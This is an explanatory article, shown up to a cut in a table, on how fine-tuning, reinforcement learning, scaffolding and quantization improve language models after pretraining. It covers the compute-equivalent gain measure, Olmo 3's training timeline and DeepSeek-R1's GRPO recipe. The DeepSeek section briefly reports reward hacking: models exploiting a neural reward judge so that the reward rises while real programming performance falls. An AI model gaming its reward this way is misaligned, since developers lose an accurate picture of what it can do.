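# How fine-tuning, scaffolding and quantization improve AI systems after pretraining

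## What is done to a model after pretraining

A large language model is a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers first set these numbers in pretraining, usually the longest training run, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which few people use directly. To turn it into a chatbot or a coding assistant, developers train it further, store its weights in a more compact format, and write software that connects it to files, search engines and other programs. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "post-training enhancements" for techniques that improve a model after its initial development, from fine-tuning it to use a web browser to asking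 it to reason step by step.

The narrower term "post-training" covers only the further training that changes the model's weights. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the term to OpenAI, which first used it prominently when it released GPT-4 in 2023. Post-training methods have changed a good deal since 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages. Large-scale reinforcement learning became central after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and by 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models and merging them into one.

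Pretraining a competitive model takes a month or more on a large cluster, while many of the later steps take days and some take an afternoon. A developer that can get its next gain from these steps can try, test and release improvements more often. If AI systems do part of this work themselves, the length of each round of development also limits how quickly one improvement can help produce another.

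### One model from start to finish

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, released the Olmo 3 family of models on 20 November 2025, along with the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of development (Ai2, *Olmo 3*). Most developers publish only the finished weights or no weights at all, so Olmo 3 is a convenient example to follow. The technical report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timeline for the larger version, which has 32 billion parameters.

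| Step | GPUs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens | 512, then 1,024 | 9.5 days, then 35 days |
| Midtraining on 100 billion selected tokens per run | two runs on 512 each | about 1.5 days, with evaluation |
| Training on long documents | 1,024 | about 1 day |
| Supervised fine-tuning | four runs on 256 each | about 2 days, with evaluation |
| Preference tuning | 64 per run | 18 hours of computing, several days in practice |
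| Reinforcement learning | – | about 5 days |
| Extended reinforcement learning, for Olmo 3.1 | 224 | 21 days |

The base model took about 47 days to train, and post-training for the first release took about nine. At two dollars per GPU-hour, those 56 days on 1,024 GPUs come to $2.75 million, excluding the experiments on smaller models that settled the recipe. Larger base models cost more, and few organisations can afford to train one twice. According to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, a start-up trained a model of about 400 billion parameters for 33 days on 2,048 newer GPUs, for roughly $20 million.

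A base model only continues text. Given a question by itself, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert describes the usual workaround of putting three to eight or more solved examples before the question, so that the most likely continuation is an answer.

Supervised fine-tuning makes the workaround unnecessary. The developer collects examples of good answers and continues training on them, which adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to produce similar answers. For Olmo 3 Think, the version that works through a problem in writing before it answers, the examples contain long passages of reasoning. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers and adjusts the weights to favour the better answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program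 or another model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

These methods change a model's weights, so the developer of a closed model decides who can use them on it, while anyone with the hardware can use them on an open-weight model. A narrow task may need only modest hardware. Snowflake's *Arctic RL* describes an RL run on 32 GPUs for a model that turns questions into database queries. Better training software cut the run from about five days to about 36 hours. At Olmo's rate of two dollars per GPU-hour, that would cost about $2,300, though Snowflake used a newer chip. The company reports a score of 48.7 on its own benchmark, against 47.9 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking means little, since Lambert treats a gap of about one point between two press releases as noise, but this small run did produce a specialist model that roughly matched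 a frontier model on the task it was trained for.

Quantization rounds a model's finished weights so that each takes fewer bits and the model needs less memory to run. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with 16 bits per number. At that precision, 32 billion weights fill 64 gigabytes; at 8 bits, they fill 32. According to NVIDIA's *Run High-Throughput Reinforcement Learning Training with End-to-End FP8 Precision*, 8-bit arithmetic also has twice the peak speed of 16-bit arithmetic. Anyone with the weights can do the rounding, usually within hours, because it needs no further training. However, rounding loses information. When NVIDIA's engineers used 8-bit numbers only for the phase of RL in which the model writes its answers, accuracy was lower than in the 16-bit run, and a statistical correction narrowed the gap without closing it.

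A scaffold, which many developers call a "harness", is the software around a model. It includes instructions, tools, memory and a loop that feeds each result back to the model. A language model only emits text, but if that text is a search request in an agreed format, the scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the next input. *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) gives the example of a model looking up the winner of the 1998 football World Cup instead of relying on what it memorised. Scaffolding doesn't change the weights, so customers without access to them can write a scaffold, and a simple one takes an afternoon. It does add compute at inference (running the trained model), because a scaffold may call the model dozens of times for one task.

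### Putting gains into one currency

Ten points gained on a mathematics test can't be compared directly with ten points gained on a general knowledge quiz, so Davidson and colleagues convert both into training compute.

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, uses the standard approximation:

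training FLOP ≈ 6 × training tokens × parameters

The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameter should change. For Olmo 3's main pretraining run, this gives 6 × 5.5 trillion tokens × 32 billion parameters, or about 10²⁴ FLOP.

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) then takes four steps. Suppose the enhancement is a calculator and the test consists of mathematics problems.

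1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance p without the enhancement. Say C is 10²⁴ FLOP and the model solves 40% of the problems.
2. Measure the performance p\* of a model with the same training compute and the enhancement. With the calculator it solves 50%.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would reach p\* without the enhancement. Suppose that larger models of the same family, with no calculator, solve 44% at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 50% at 5 × 10²⁴. Then C′ is 5 × 10²⁴.
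4. Divide. CEG = C′/C = 5.

The definition assumes that developers use C and C′ as well as they can, since a badly trained comparison model would make the enhancement seem more effective than it is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, applies nearly the same idea to software progress in general, and multiplies the gain by the actual compute to get "effective compute". In the example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

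But that holds only on this test. A calculator doesn't help with translation, whereas five times the pretraining would probably improve both translation and the score on this test. The CEG also depends on how quickly scores rise with compute. If each doubling of compute added just one point on some other test, the same ten-point gain would need ten doublings, and the CEG would be 1,024. So a very large CEG can mean that the enhancement is powerful or that pretraining barely raises scores on the test.

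Researchers seldom have a larger model with exactly the right score, so Davidson and colleagues often settle for a lower bound. If the enhanced model beats one trained with 20 times the compute, for example, the CEG is above 20. A CEG measured at one scale also does not carry over to another. Epoch AI cites an experiment on two model designs in which the newer one's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. CEG measures only the benefit, so the one-off cost of any fine-tuning and the extra cost of each use have to be counted separately.

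### Teaching, eliciting and making cheaper

The same rise in a score can have different causes. Further training may teach a model something new. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from the code editor company Cursor, describes a plausible example. Cursor used RL to train its model to summarize its work so far when it runs out of room for text in the middle of a task, then continue from the summary.

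Elicitation, by contrast, brings out an ability that the model already has but does not reliably show. The clearest examples leave the model's weights unchanged. Lambert relays a post-mortem from vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, on the open-weight model Kimi K2. Three bugs in the serving software had kept the model's success rate at calling tools below 20%. Fixing them raised the rate to 99.9% without any further training.

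When training changes the weights, it is much harder to tell whether it taught the model a new ability or elicited one it already had. One common tool for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in 64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. If RL then raises the success rate on the first attempt to 90%, pass@1 has risen by 85 percentage points, but pass@64 could rise by only about 4, so one could fairly call the ability latent before training.

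Developers can deliberately train latent abilities into a base model. Ettinger and colleagues built the Olmo 3 base model so that post-training could easily elicit reasoning and tool use, and they put instructions and written reasoning into the midtraining data for that purpose. Post-training therefore brings out some of what the same team added a few days earlier.

An enhancement can also leave the ability where it was and lower its price. Quantization does this, and so does distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Epoch AI gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher for 3% of the training compute. A quantized model that gets one attempt per question will score about the same as before or slightly worse, so its CEG is no better than about 1. The benefit appears once the comparison fixes the budget instead of the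 number of attempts. For the model with the 5% success rate, halving the price buys 20 attempts instead of 10, and the chance of at least one correct answer goes from 40% to 64%. (This helps only if something, such as a test suite, can pick out the correct one.)

RL can instead make a model more expensive to run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that RL improves models mainly by letting them make productive use of longer outputs, so users pay for the gain again at every query. Ord also estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast, and that the data on RL scaling are thin. Such limited data weaken confident claims on either side.

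### When the later training outgrows the first

Improving a model without a new full training run was once almost always cheap, but it can now take a larger share of the resources used for the original training. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues put typical fine-tuning costs below 1% of the cost of the original training. Raschka gives $294,000 for the training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, about 5% of the $5.6 million usually quoted for V3 itself. The 21-day RL run behind Olmo 3.1 used roughly 113,000 GPU-hours, or 12% of the main pretraining run's total.

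Cursor announced on 9 February 2026 that it had scaled RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training Composer 1.5 had used more compute than pretraining its base model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the compute to additional training and RL. If the other 15% is the pretraining of its base model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, the later training used between five and six times as much compute as the pretraining. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 start from the same Kimi checkpoint and were released 60 days apart, in March and May 2026. Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and Composer 2.5 scored 69.3%. All these figures are Cursor's own, and it gave no FLOP counts to support the compute percentages.

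Lambert shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining falls from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training with RL rises from 5% to 55%. This outside estimate is partly a projection and covers everything the two companies run, so it doesn't show the split for any one model or establish that pretraining now takes the smaller share of compute everywhere. Epoch AI considers the public data on post-training compute too scarce to support a trend.

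Research on how best to divide a single budget instead favors pretraining. In the theoretical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining gets the largest share, and the best share for RL first rises with the total budget and then falls. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested the split on small models. For the smallest, with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL grew from 5% to 32% as the budget increased. That model is 1,600 times smaller than Olmo 3, so the percentages may not transfer. Cursor's split could also look so different simply because Moonshot had already paid for the pretraining of Kimi K2.5 and published the weights. When a company gets its base model free, nearly all its spending on the model goes to post-training.

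Post-training that needs a lot of compute limits who can do it. Lambert compares complete post-training at the frontier with pretraining at the start of 2023, when pretraining was beginning to require more resources than most groups could get. Updates can still be frequent. Cursor also trains Composer on its users' real interactions, and reports that it ships an improved checkpoint several times a day.

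## The 2023 survey that converted enhancements into training compute

In December 2023, when fine-tuning still cost little compared with pretraining, Davidson and colleagues published the first systematic attempt to compare post-training enhancements. They sorted about fourteen examples into five groups. Tool enhancements teach a model to use something external, such as a browser or a calculator. Prompting enhancements change the model's input text, for example by adding solved problems. Scaffolding enhancements are programs that pass text between several calls to the model, as in an agent. Solution choice means generating many answers and picking one, and data enhancements provide better fine-tuning data. The groups overlap, since many agents also generate several candidate answers.

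Davidson and colleagues took their lower bounds from other people's results rather than running experiments. Where no small enhanced model had beaten a larger one, they sometimes accepted one that came close, or drew a line through the scores of the unenhanced models to estimate how much compute an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced score.

### Toolformer, worked through

Toolformer is a 2023 language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. Its developers started from GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters that took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to pretrain.

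The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 262 million tokens. By the usual approximation, this took 6 × 262 million × 6 billion, or roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, a little under 0.1% of the compute used to train GPT-J.

Toolformer then beat the largest version of GPT-3, which had no tools, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Dividing that by 1.5 × 10²² FLOP gives 20.7, so the CEG on those tests is above 20.

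On question answering, Davidson and colleagues compared Toolformer with a different model, the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, and got a CEG above 7. Toolformer did not improve significantly on translation, even though it could use a translation tool, so its CEG was about 1. The CEG from one fine-tuning run therefore ranged from about 1 to 20, depending on the test.

GPT-J and GPT-3 also come from different developers and were trained on different data, so part of the factor of 20 may reflect how well each developer used its compute. The survey acknowledges this for Toolformer and one other estimate.

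### Gains and running costs

The same procedure produced the figures below, which Davidson and colleagues treat as rough individually and informative together.

| Enhancement | What it does | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost per answer, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Puts solved examples in the prompt | Above 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks; about 2 on some other tests | None | 5 to 50 |
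| Chain of thought | Prompts the model to reason in steps | Above 9 on several tests | None | 10 |
| LATS, an agent | Explores a tree of attempts, tests them and reflects on failures | Above 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | None | 80 |
| Verification | Rates 100 candidate answers and submits the best | Above 26 on mathematical word problems | 0.05% | 200 |
| Cleaned data (Minerva) | Fine-tunes on carefully processed technical papers | About 5 on easier tests; above 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | 1 |
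| Learning from a teacher (Orca) | Fine-tunes a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1 |
| InstructGPT | Fine-tunes on human demonstrations, then applies RL with human preferences | Above 3,900 on following instructions; above 130 on a few language tests; no gain on many others | 0.3% | 1 |

The survey's figure for InstructGPT comes from human judges' comparisons of answers from models of different sizes. Supervised fine-tuning improved the judges' ratings by more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and RL improved them by more than a further 130-fold increase would have. The survey multiplies 30 by 130 to get 3,900. But RL had trained the model to produce answers that people prefer, which is what this test measures.

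Verification shows how much the last column matters. With verification, a GPT-3 model of about 6 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter version. The larger model needs about 29 times as much compute per token, but the smaller one uses 200 times its usual compute to generate and rate 100 answers. Each final answer from the smaller model therefore takes about seven times as much compute as an answer from the larger one.

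Whether verification saves compute overall depends on how many answers are needed. At about 200 tokens per problem, verification uses roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP more per answer, while not having to train the large model saves 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The extra compute would cancel out the saving after some 700 million answers. A research demonstration would need fewer than that, but a service with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number in days.

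The table also leaves out human labor. In a later version of verification, people marked each step of the training solutions as right or wrong instead of checking only the final answer. The survey puts the gain at about 8 and the fine-tuning at 0.001% of pretraining compute. But labelling the 800,000 steps in the training set would take more than 1,100 hours, even at five seconds each.

### What a bound of 26 measures

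Few-shot prompting and verification both have a CEG "above 26". The number is 175 divided by 6.7, the sizes of two GPT-3 models in billions of parameters. OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on the same 300 billion tokens, so the ratio of sizes is also the ratio of training compute. The 130 in the InstructGPT row is 175 divided by 1.3. The 9 and the 67 come from Google's PaLM family, which had models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

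So these figures depend heavily on which models OpenAI and Google trained. If OpenAI had trained a GPT-3 with a trillion parameters, and verification had beaten that too, verification's bound would have been about 150. The table therefore doesn't rank the methods, and cleaned data (above 67) isn't necessarily a stronger method than verification (above 26).

Training every PaLM model on the same amount of text also meant that the larger ones used compute inefficiently. The 540-billion-parameter model saw about 1.4 tokens per parameter, while the 8-billion-parameter model saw almost 100. With more text and fewer parameters, the same compute would have produced a better large model, which the enhanced small models would have found harder to beat. The inefficient training therefore raises the CEG.

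In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues check how much difference this might make. They recalculate the gain from chain of thought with newer models of 52 and 175 billion parameters, which they expect to be better trained. On seven of eight tests, the CEG is between 1.2 and 2, where the original estimate was above 9. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the larger model did worse than the smaller one without the prompt, and the calculation gives a meaningless 0.05. Better training could explain the drop, but so could the new tests, which involve less mathematics. Still, this is the only time the survey measures the same method twice, and most of the gain disappears in the second measurement.

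Test selection has a similar effect. Inventors of a method have an incentive to report the tests on which it does well, and to compare it with a larger model when that makes the method look good. RETRO, which lets a model look up similar passages while it predicts text, reached a CEG of 43 on one collection of Wikipedia articles but gained almost nothing on two other datasets. Lifland, Becker and Campos point out in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* that the Wikipedia collection contains text very similar to the training data.

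Estimates from a fitted line can have larger errors. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, and the survey assumes that it took ten times the training compute. LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier agent. If every 15 points requires ten times the compute, 39 points requires 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the compute. The line is fitted to only two models, and OpenAI has not published the training compute of either. On a mathematics test, the same kind of line gives a CEG of 1.2 million for Minerva combined with a vote among many answers. The authors call some of these figures implausibly high.

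The survey gives no training-compute figure for many scaffolds. A language model cannot play Minecraft or operate laboratory equipment without a scaffold, so no amount of pretraining compute would let it match the enhanced system. The survey suggests comparing one agent with another instead, but found little data for doing so.

These comparisons apply to the model sizes in the original papers. Chain of thought helped large models more than small ones, and the smallest versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. Epoch AI suspects that RL from human feedback and reasoning training would have been of little use on a model as small as GPT-2, even though they became important at the scale of GPT-4. A gain measured on old models could therefore be too low for current ones. It could also be too high if the newer model already does by itself what the enhancement used to add.

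Controlled experiments would remove some of these problems. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* trained a small GPT-2-style model of about 165 million parameters with and without various changes to the algorithm, and compared how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. This keeps the model family and the data fixed. But it tests changes to pretraining, and a model that small is unlikely to show gains that only appear at scale.

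### Adding the gains together

Davidson and colleagues argued that developers should leave a safety margin for enhancements that nobody has invented yet. The need for a margin is clearest for a model whose weights have leaked, since its developer can't take it back and other people can keep improving it. Setting the size of the margin requires knowing how much all the enhancements add up to and how fast the total grows. Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate both in March 2024 for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment.

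They first lowered the survey's figures to reflect gains on an imaginary "average task". WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, had a CEG of 20 for question answering. Since the browser seemed useful for about two of the five kinds of task they cared about, they multiplied 20 by two fifths to get 8. They cut InstructGPT's figure from 3,900 to 30 and set chain of thought's at 3, which is between its original estimate and the much lower one in the appendix.

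Multiplying the gains to estimate the methods' combined effect would assume that each method helps just as much when the others are already in place, which Davidson and colleagues doubted. The evidence is limited and mixed. On one set of school mathematics problems, adding a majority vote to Minerva's cleaned data raised the estimated CEG only from 5 to 6, but on a set of university course problems, it raised it from 67 to 2,400. On HotpotQA, the gains from LATS and an older agent method called ReAct also seemed to multiply almost fully, although Lifland and colleagues had expected LATS to make ReAct redundant.

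They settled on a discount. Within each of the five groups, they guessed how well each method combines with the earlier ones. They then sorted the five group totals from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and combined them as follows:

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.22 × C₄^0.13

Each exponent is 0.6 times the one before. By late 2023, the group totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. The formula combines these into a total of about 45,000. If GPT-3 improved by that factor, it would match an unenhanced model trained with some 700 times the estimated compute of GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

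The total is also extremely sensitive to the 0.6, which the authors chose by weighing a few considerations and checking what looked right. The total would be about 3,200 with 0.4 and 2.4 million with 0.8. The forecast is meant to cover only enhancements that make a model at most 100 times as expensive to run, but verification alone exceeds that limit.

The best-fitting line through Lifland and colleagues' totals rises tenfold per year, but they did not ask anyone to rely on it. They mainly concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that someone needed to run experiments, above all on how well different enhancements combine.

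### What reasoning training is worth

Chain of thought began as a prompting technique. In 2024, OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, to use it by fine-tuning on written reasoning and then applying RL. This made the survey's estimate for chain-of-thought prompting mostly of historical interest, and raised the question of how much additional training compute the trained version was equivalent to.

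Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, gives the most direct answer. Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models, and used it to calculate the CEG of o1 over GPT-4o, its likely base. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the CEG was about 9. Other tests and other pairs of models, including two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, gave values between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

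This method has some advantages over the survey's. A curve fitted to several models depends less on the size of any one of them, and an S-shaped curve accounts for the fact that scores can't exceed 100%. But the pairings are less certain, because OpenAI has not said which model o3 started from, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than its reasoning training.

Reasoning training also seems to help with a wider range of tasks than most of the methods from 2023. Among the tests in Epoch AI's collection with suitable pairs of models, only about 10% showed essentially no gain, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. The tests with essentially no gain include one on writing fiction and one on identifying where a photograph was taken. The largest gains came in areas such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Since benchmarks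 favor questions with checkable answers, the 10% figure probably understates how often reasoning training fails to help in ordinary use.

The tenfold gain includes the effect of longer answers. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended thinking on and off, and attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to the extra thinking. The two effects multiply, so an even split would make each a factor of about 3.2. But even with extended thinking off, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain attributed to training also comes from using more compute at inference. Turning extended thinking on increased its output by a further factor of 10 to 20.

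Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* illustrates the effect of a tenfold increase by comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams that people also take. GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute and scored about one standard deviation higher, with gaps from 0.5 on the SAT to 1.4 on the verbal part of the GRE. Redwood describes its estimates as speculative, and they reflect a broad improvement from a better base model, whereas a CEG of 10 from reasoning training is more uneven.

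Ho and Berg thought that, at least on these tests, reasoning training was plausibly a bigger step than the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. That comparison now looks doubtful. The scaling experiment that Epoch AI cites compared the Transformer with an older design, the LSTM. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the Transformer's advantage is more than 20,000-fold. Such a long extrapolation may well be wrong, but it no longer makes much sense to measure other advances against a fixed figure for the Transformer.

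The amount of compute used for enhancements has changed as well. Ho and Berg assumed that their reasoning models had taken less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that reasoning-training compute grew about tenfold from o1 to o3, and warns that a few more increases of that size would bring it level with the largest training runs. An enhancement that uses 0.1% of pretraining compute adds a negligible amount to the total. But if 85% of the compute goes to later training, as Cursor claims, the total is nearly seven times the pretraining compute. A CEG of 10 would then leave a net gain of only about 1.5 per unit of training compute.

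Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a list of its work with entries up to September 2026, contains no newer compute-equivalent estimate for reasoning training. There is also no reliable figure for how fast such gains accumulate. For software progress as a whole, including post-training, Ho's best guess in February 2026 was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold. He added that his answer might vary from day to day. For post-training alone, the main estimate he knew of was a threefold yearly gain, given in Anthropic's safety policy. The company calls this estimate informal and does not explain it.

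## DeepSeek-R1: reinforcement learning on an unchanged base model

Ho and Berg had to estimate the value of reasoning training because OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1. In January 2025, by contrast, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released the weights of two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, and described their training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which covers the algorithm, the settings, the scores after each stage and the cost. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* that September.

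R1 and R1-Zero both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. R1-Zero is the cleaner experiment because DeepSeek applied RL directly to the base model, without first fine-tuning it on example answers, so no other training can explain the change in its scores.

### One step of training

For every question, the training of R1-Zero repeats the same four operations:

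1. The model writes 16 answers to the question. They differ because the choice of each token is partly random.
2. A program scores each answer. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final result with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases.
3. The program works out each answer's advantage, meaning how much better it scored than the rest of its group.
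4. An update to the weights makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The third operation gives the algorithm its name, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). If a group has G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Take a group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1.

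If only the first answer were correct, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct answer would get +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success moves the weights more than a common one. If all four answers were wrong, every reward would equal the mean, and the model would learn nothing from the group.

The update then changes the weights to increase the group's average of

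min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ) − β × D

Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the new weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Raising ρᵢ increases the objective when the advantage is positive and decreases it when the advantage is negative. Clipping removes any gain from moving ρᵢ beyond limits set by ε. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β, which was 0.001 in this run, sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without keeping the model close to its starting point.

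PPO, an older algorithm, estimates advantages with a second model of about the same size, which predicts the final reward from a partial answer. This is hard when the main model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of a second model. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at mathematics with its usual settings but nearly matched it after careful tuning. So GRPO mostly saves memory and tuning effort, and the choice of algorithm probably doesn't explain much of R1-Zero's improvement.

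DeepSeek gave equal weight to a reward for correctness and a rule-based reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the requested format. It did not use another neural network to judge the reasoning, because models learn to exploit such judges during long reinforcement learning runs. DeepSeek saw this happen later with a reward model for helpfulness, when the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* notes that a program can verify answers in mathematics and code, whereas human preferences are subjective. Even within mathematics, DeepSeek left out proofs because it could not easily check them.

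In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512. Over 10,400 steps, it wrote about 5.3 million answers. This training included no worked solutions to the problems.

### What improved and what got worse

DeepSeek tracked progress mainly on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On the 2024 problems, the average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The average human competitor scores far lower.

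The answers also grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared in the first 4,000 steps and became common only after about 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the length jumped. Some of the gain therefore comes from using more compute at inference.

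However, extra inference compute is not enough by itself. GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, scored 9.3% on the same AIME problems, and taking a majority vote among 64 of its answers raised this to only 13.4%. On a larger set of competition problems from 2024, GPT-4o used 711 tokens per answer and R1 used 8,793. At that rate, 64 answers from GPT-4o take about five times as many tokens as one from R1, but most of them repeat the same mistakes.

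The table compares R1-Zero and R1 with V3, which is the same base model after DeepSeek's ordinary post-training.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, hard science questions | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, bugs in real software | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
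| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval, following format instructions | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

Ordinary post-training had already raised the base model to 39.2% on AIME, so RL added about 39 points over DeepSeek's existing methods, rather than the full 62. R1-Zero was much worse than V3 at editing code and following instructions. On IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, it scored even lower than the base model's 58.6. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is small because DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering, where checking one answer takes a long time.

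R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek built R1 to fix this, and its score on AIME 2024 after each stage shows where the reasoning came from:

1. Fine-tuning V3-Base on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct answers, rewritten for readability, gave 59.0%.
2. RL with checkable rewards, plus a reward for staying in one language, raised the score to 74.0%.
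3. DeepSeek used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct solutions, added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on all of them. This gave 78.1%.
4. A second round of RL, partly with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, gave 79.8% and improved chat and instruction following much more.

The stage 3 model matched R1-Zero without any RL training itself. DeepSeek needed RL to find the useful reasoning, but supervised fine-tuning could then transfer it to a fresh copy of the base model.

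### What the RL stage cost

R1-Zero's RL run took about 198 hours on 512 NVIDIA H800 GPUs, or 101,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek estimates the cost at $202,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 2.66 million GPU-hours for pretraining, so RL used 3.8% as much GPU time. The RL run lasted about eight days, while pretraining took about 55 days on four times as many GPUs.

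R1 needed another 41,000 GPU-hours for training and 5,000 for generating data. This brought the total to 147,000, or the $294,000 that Raschka quotes. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* notes that public discussion often confused pretraining with the reinforcement learning phase, and recalculates the pretraining cost as about $5.3 million.

These figures cover only the final runs. DeepSeek first tested RL on a smaller model with other GPUs. It also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and searching for answers with a method from game-playing programs, but neither worked at scale. Ettinger and colleagues reported elapsed time for Olmo 3 partly because a single dollar figure leaves out repeated runs and evaluations. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, an outside analysis, estimates that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, though that hardware served many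 projects. A few hundred thousand dollars is a reasonable estimate for repeating the R1 recipe on an existing base model, but developing the recipe cost more.

### Copying the result

Smaller models can get much of the benefit of R1's training with less compute than repeating the recipe would take. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family, on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, without applying any RL to them. It also ran the RL recipe directly on a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters, for more than 10,000 steps, to test whether a small model could reach similar performance without examples from a larger model.

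| Model | Reasoning training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
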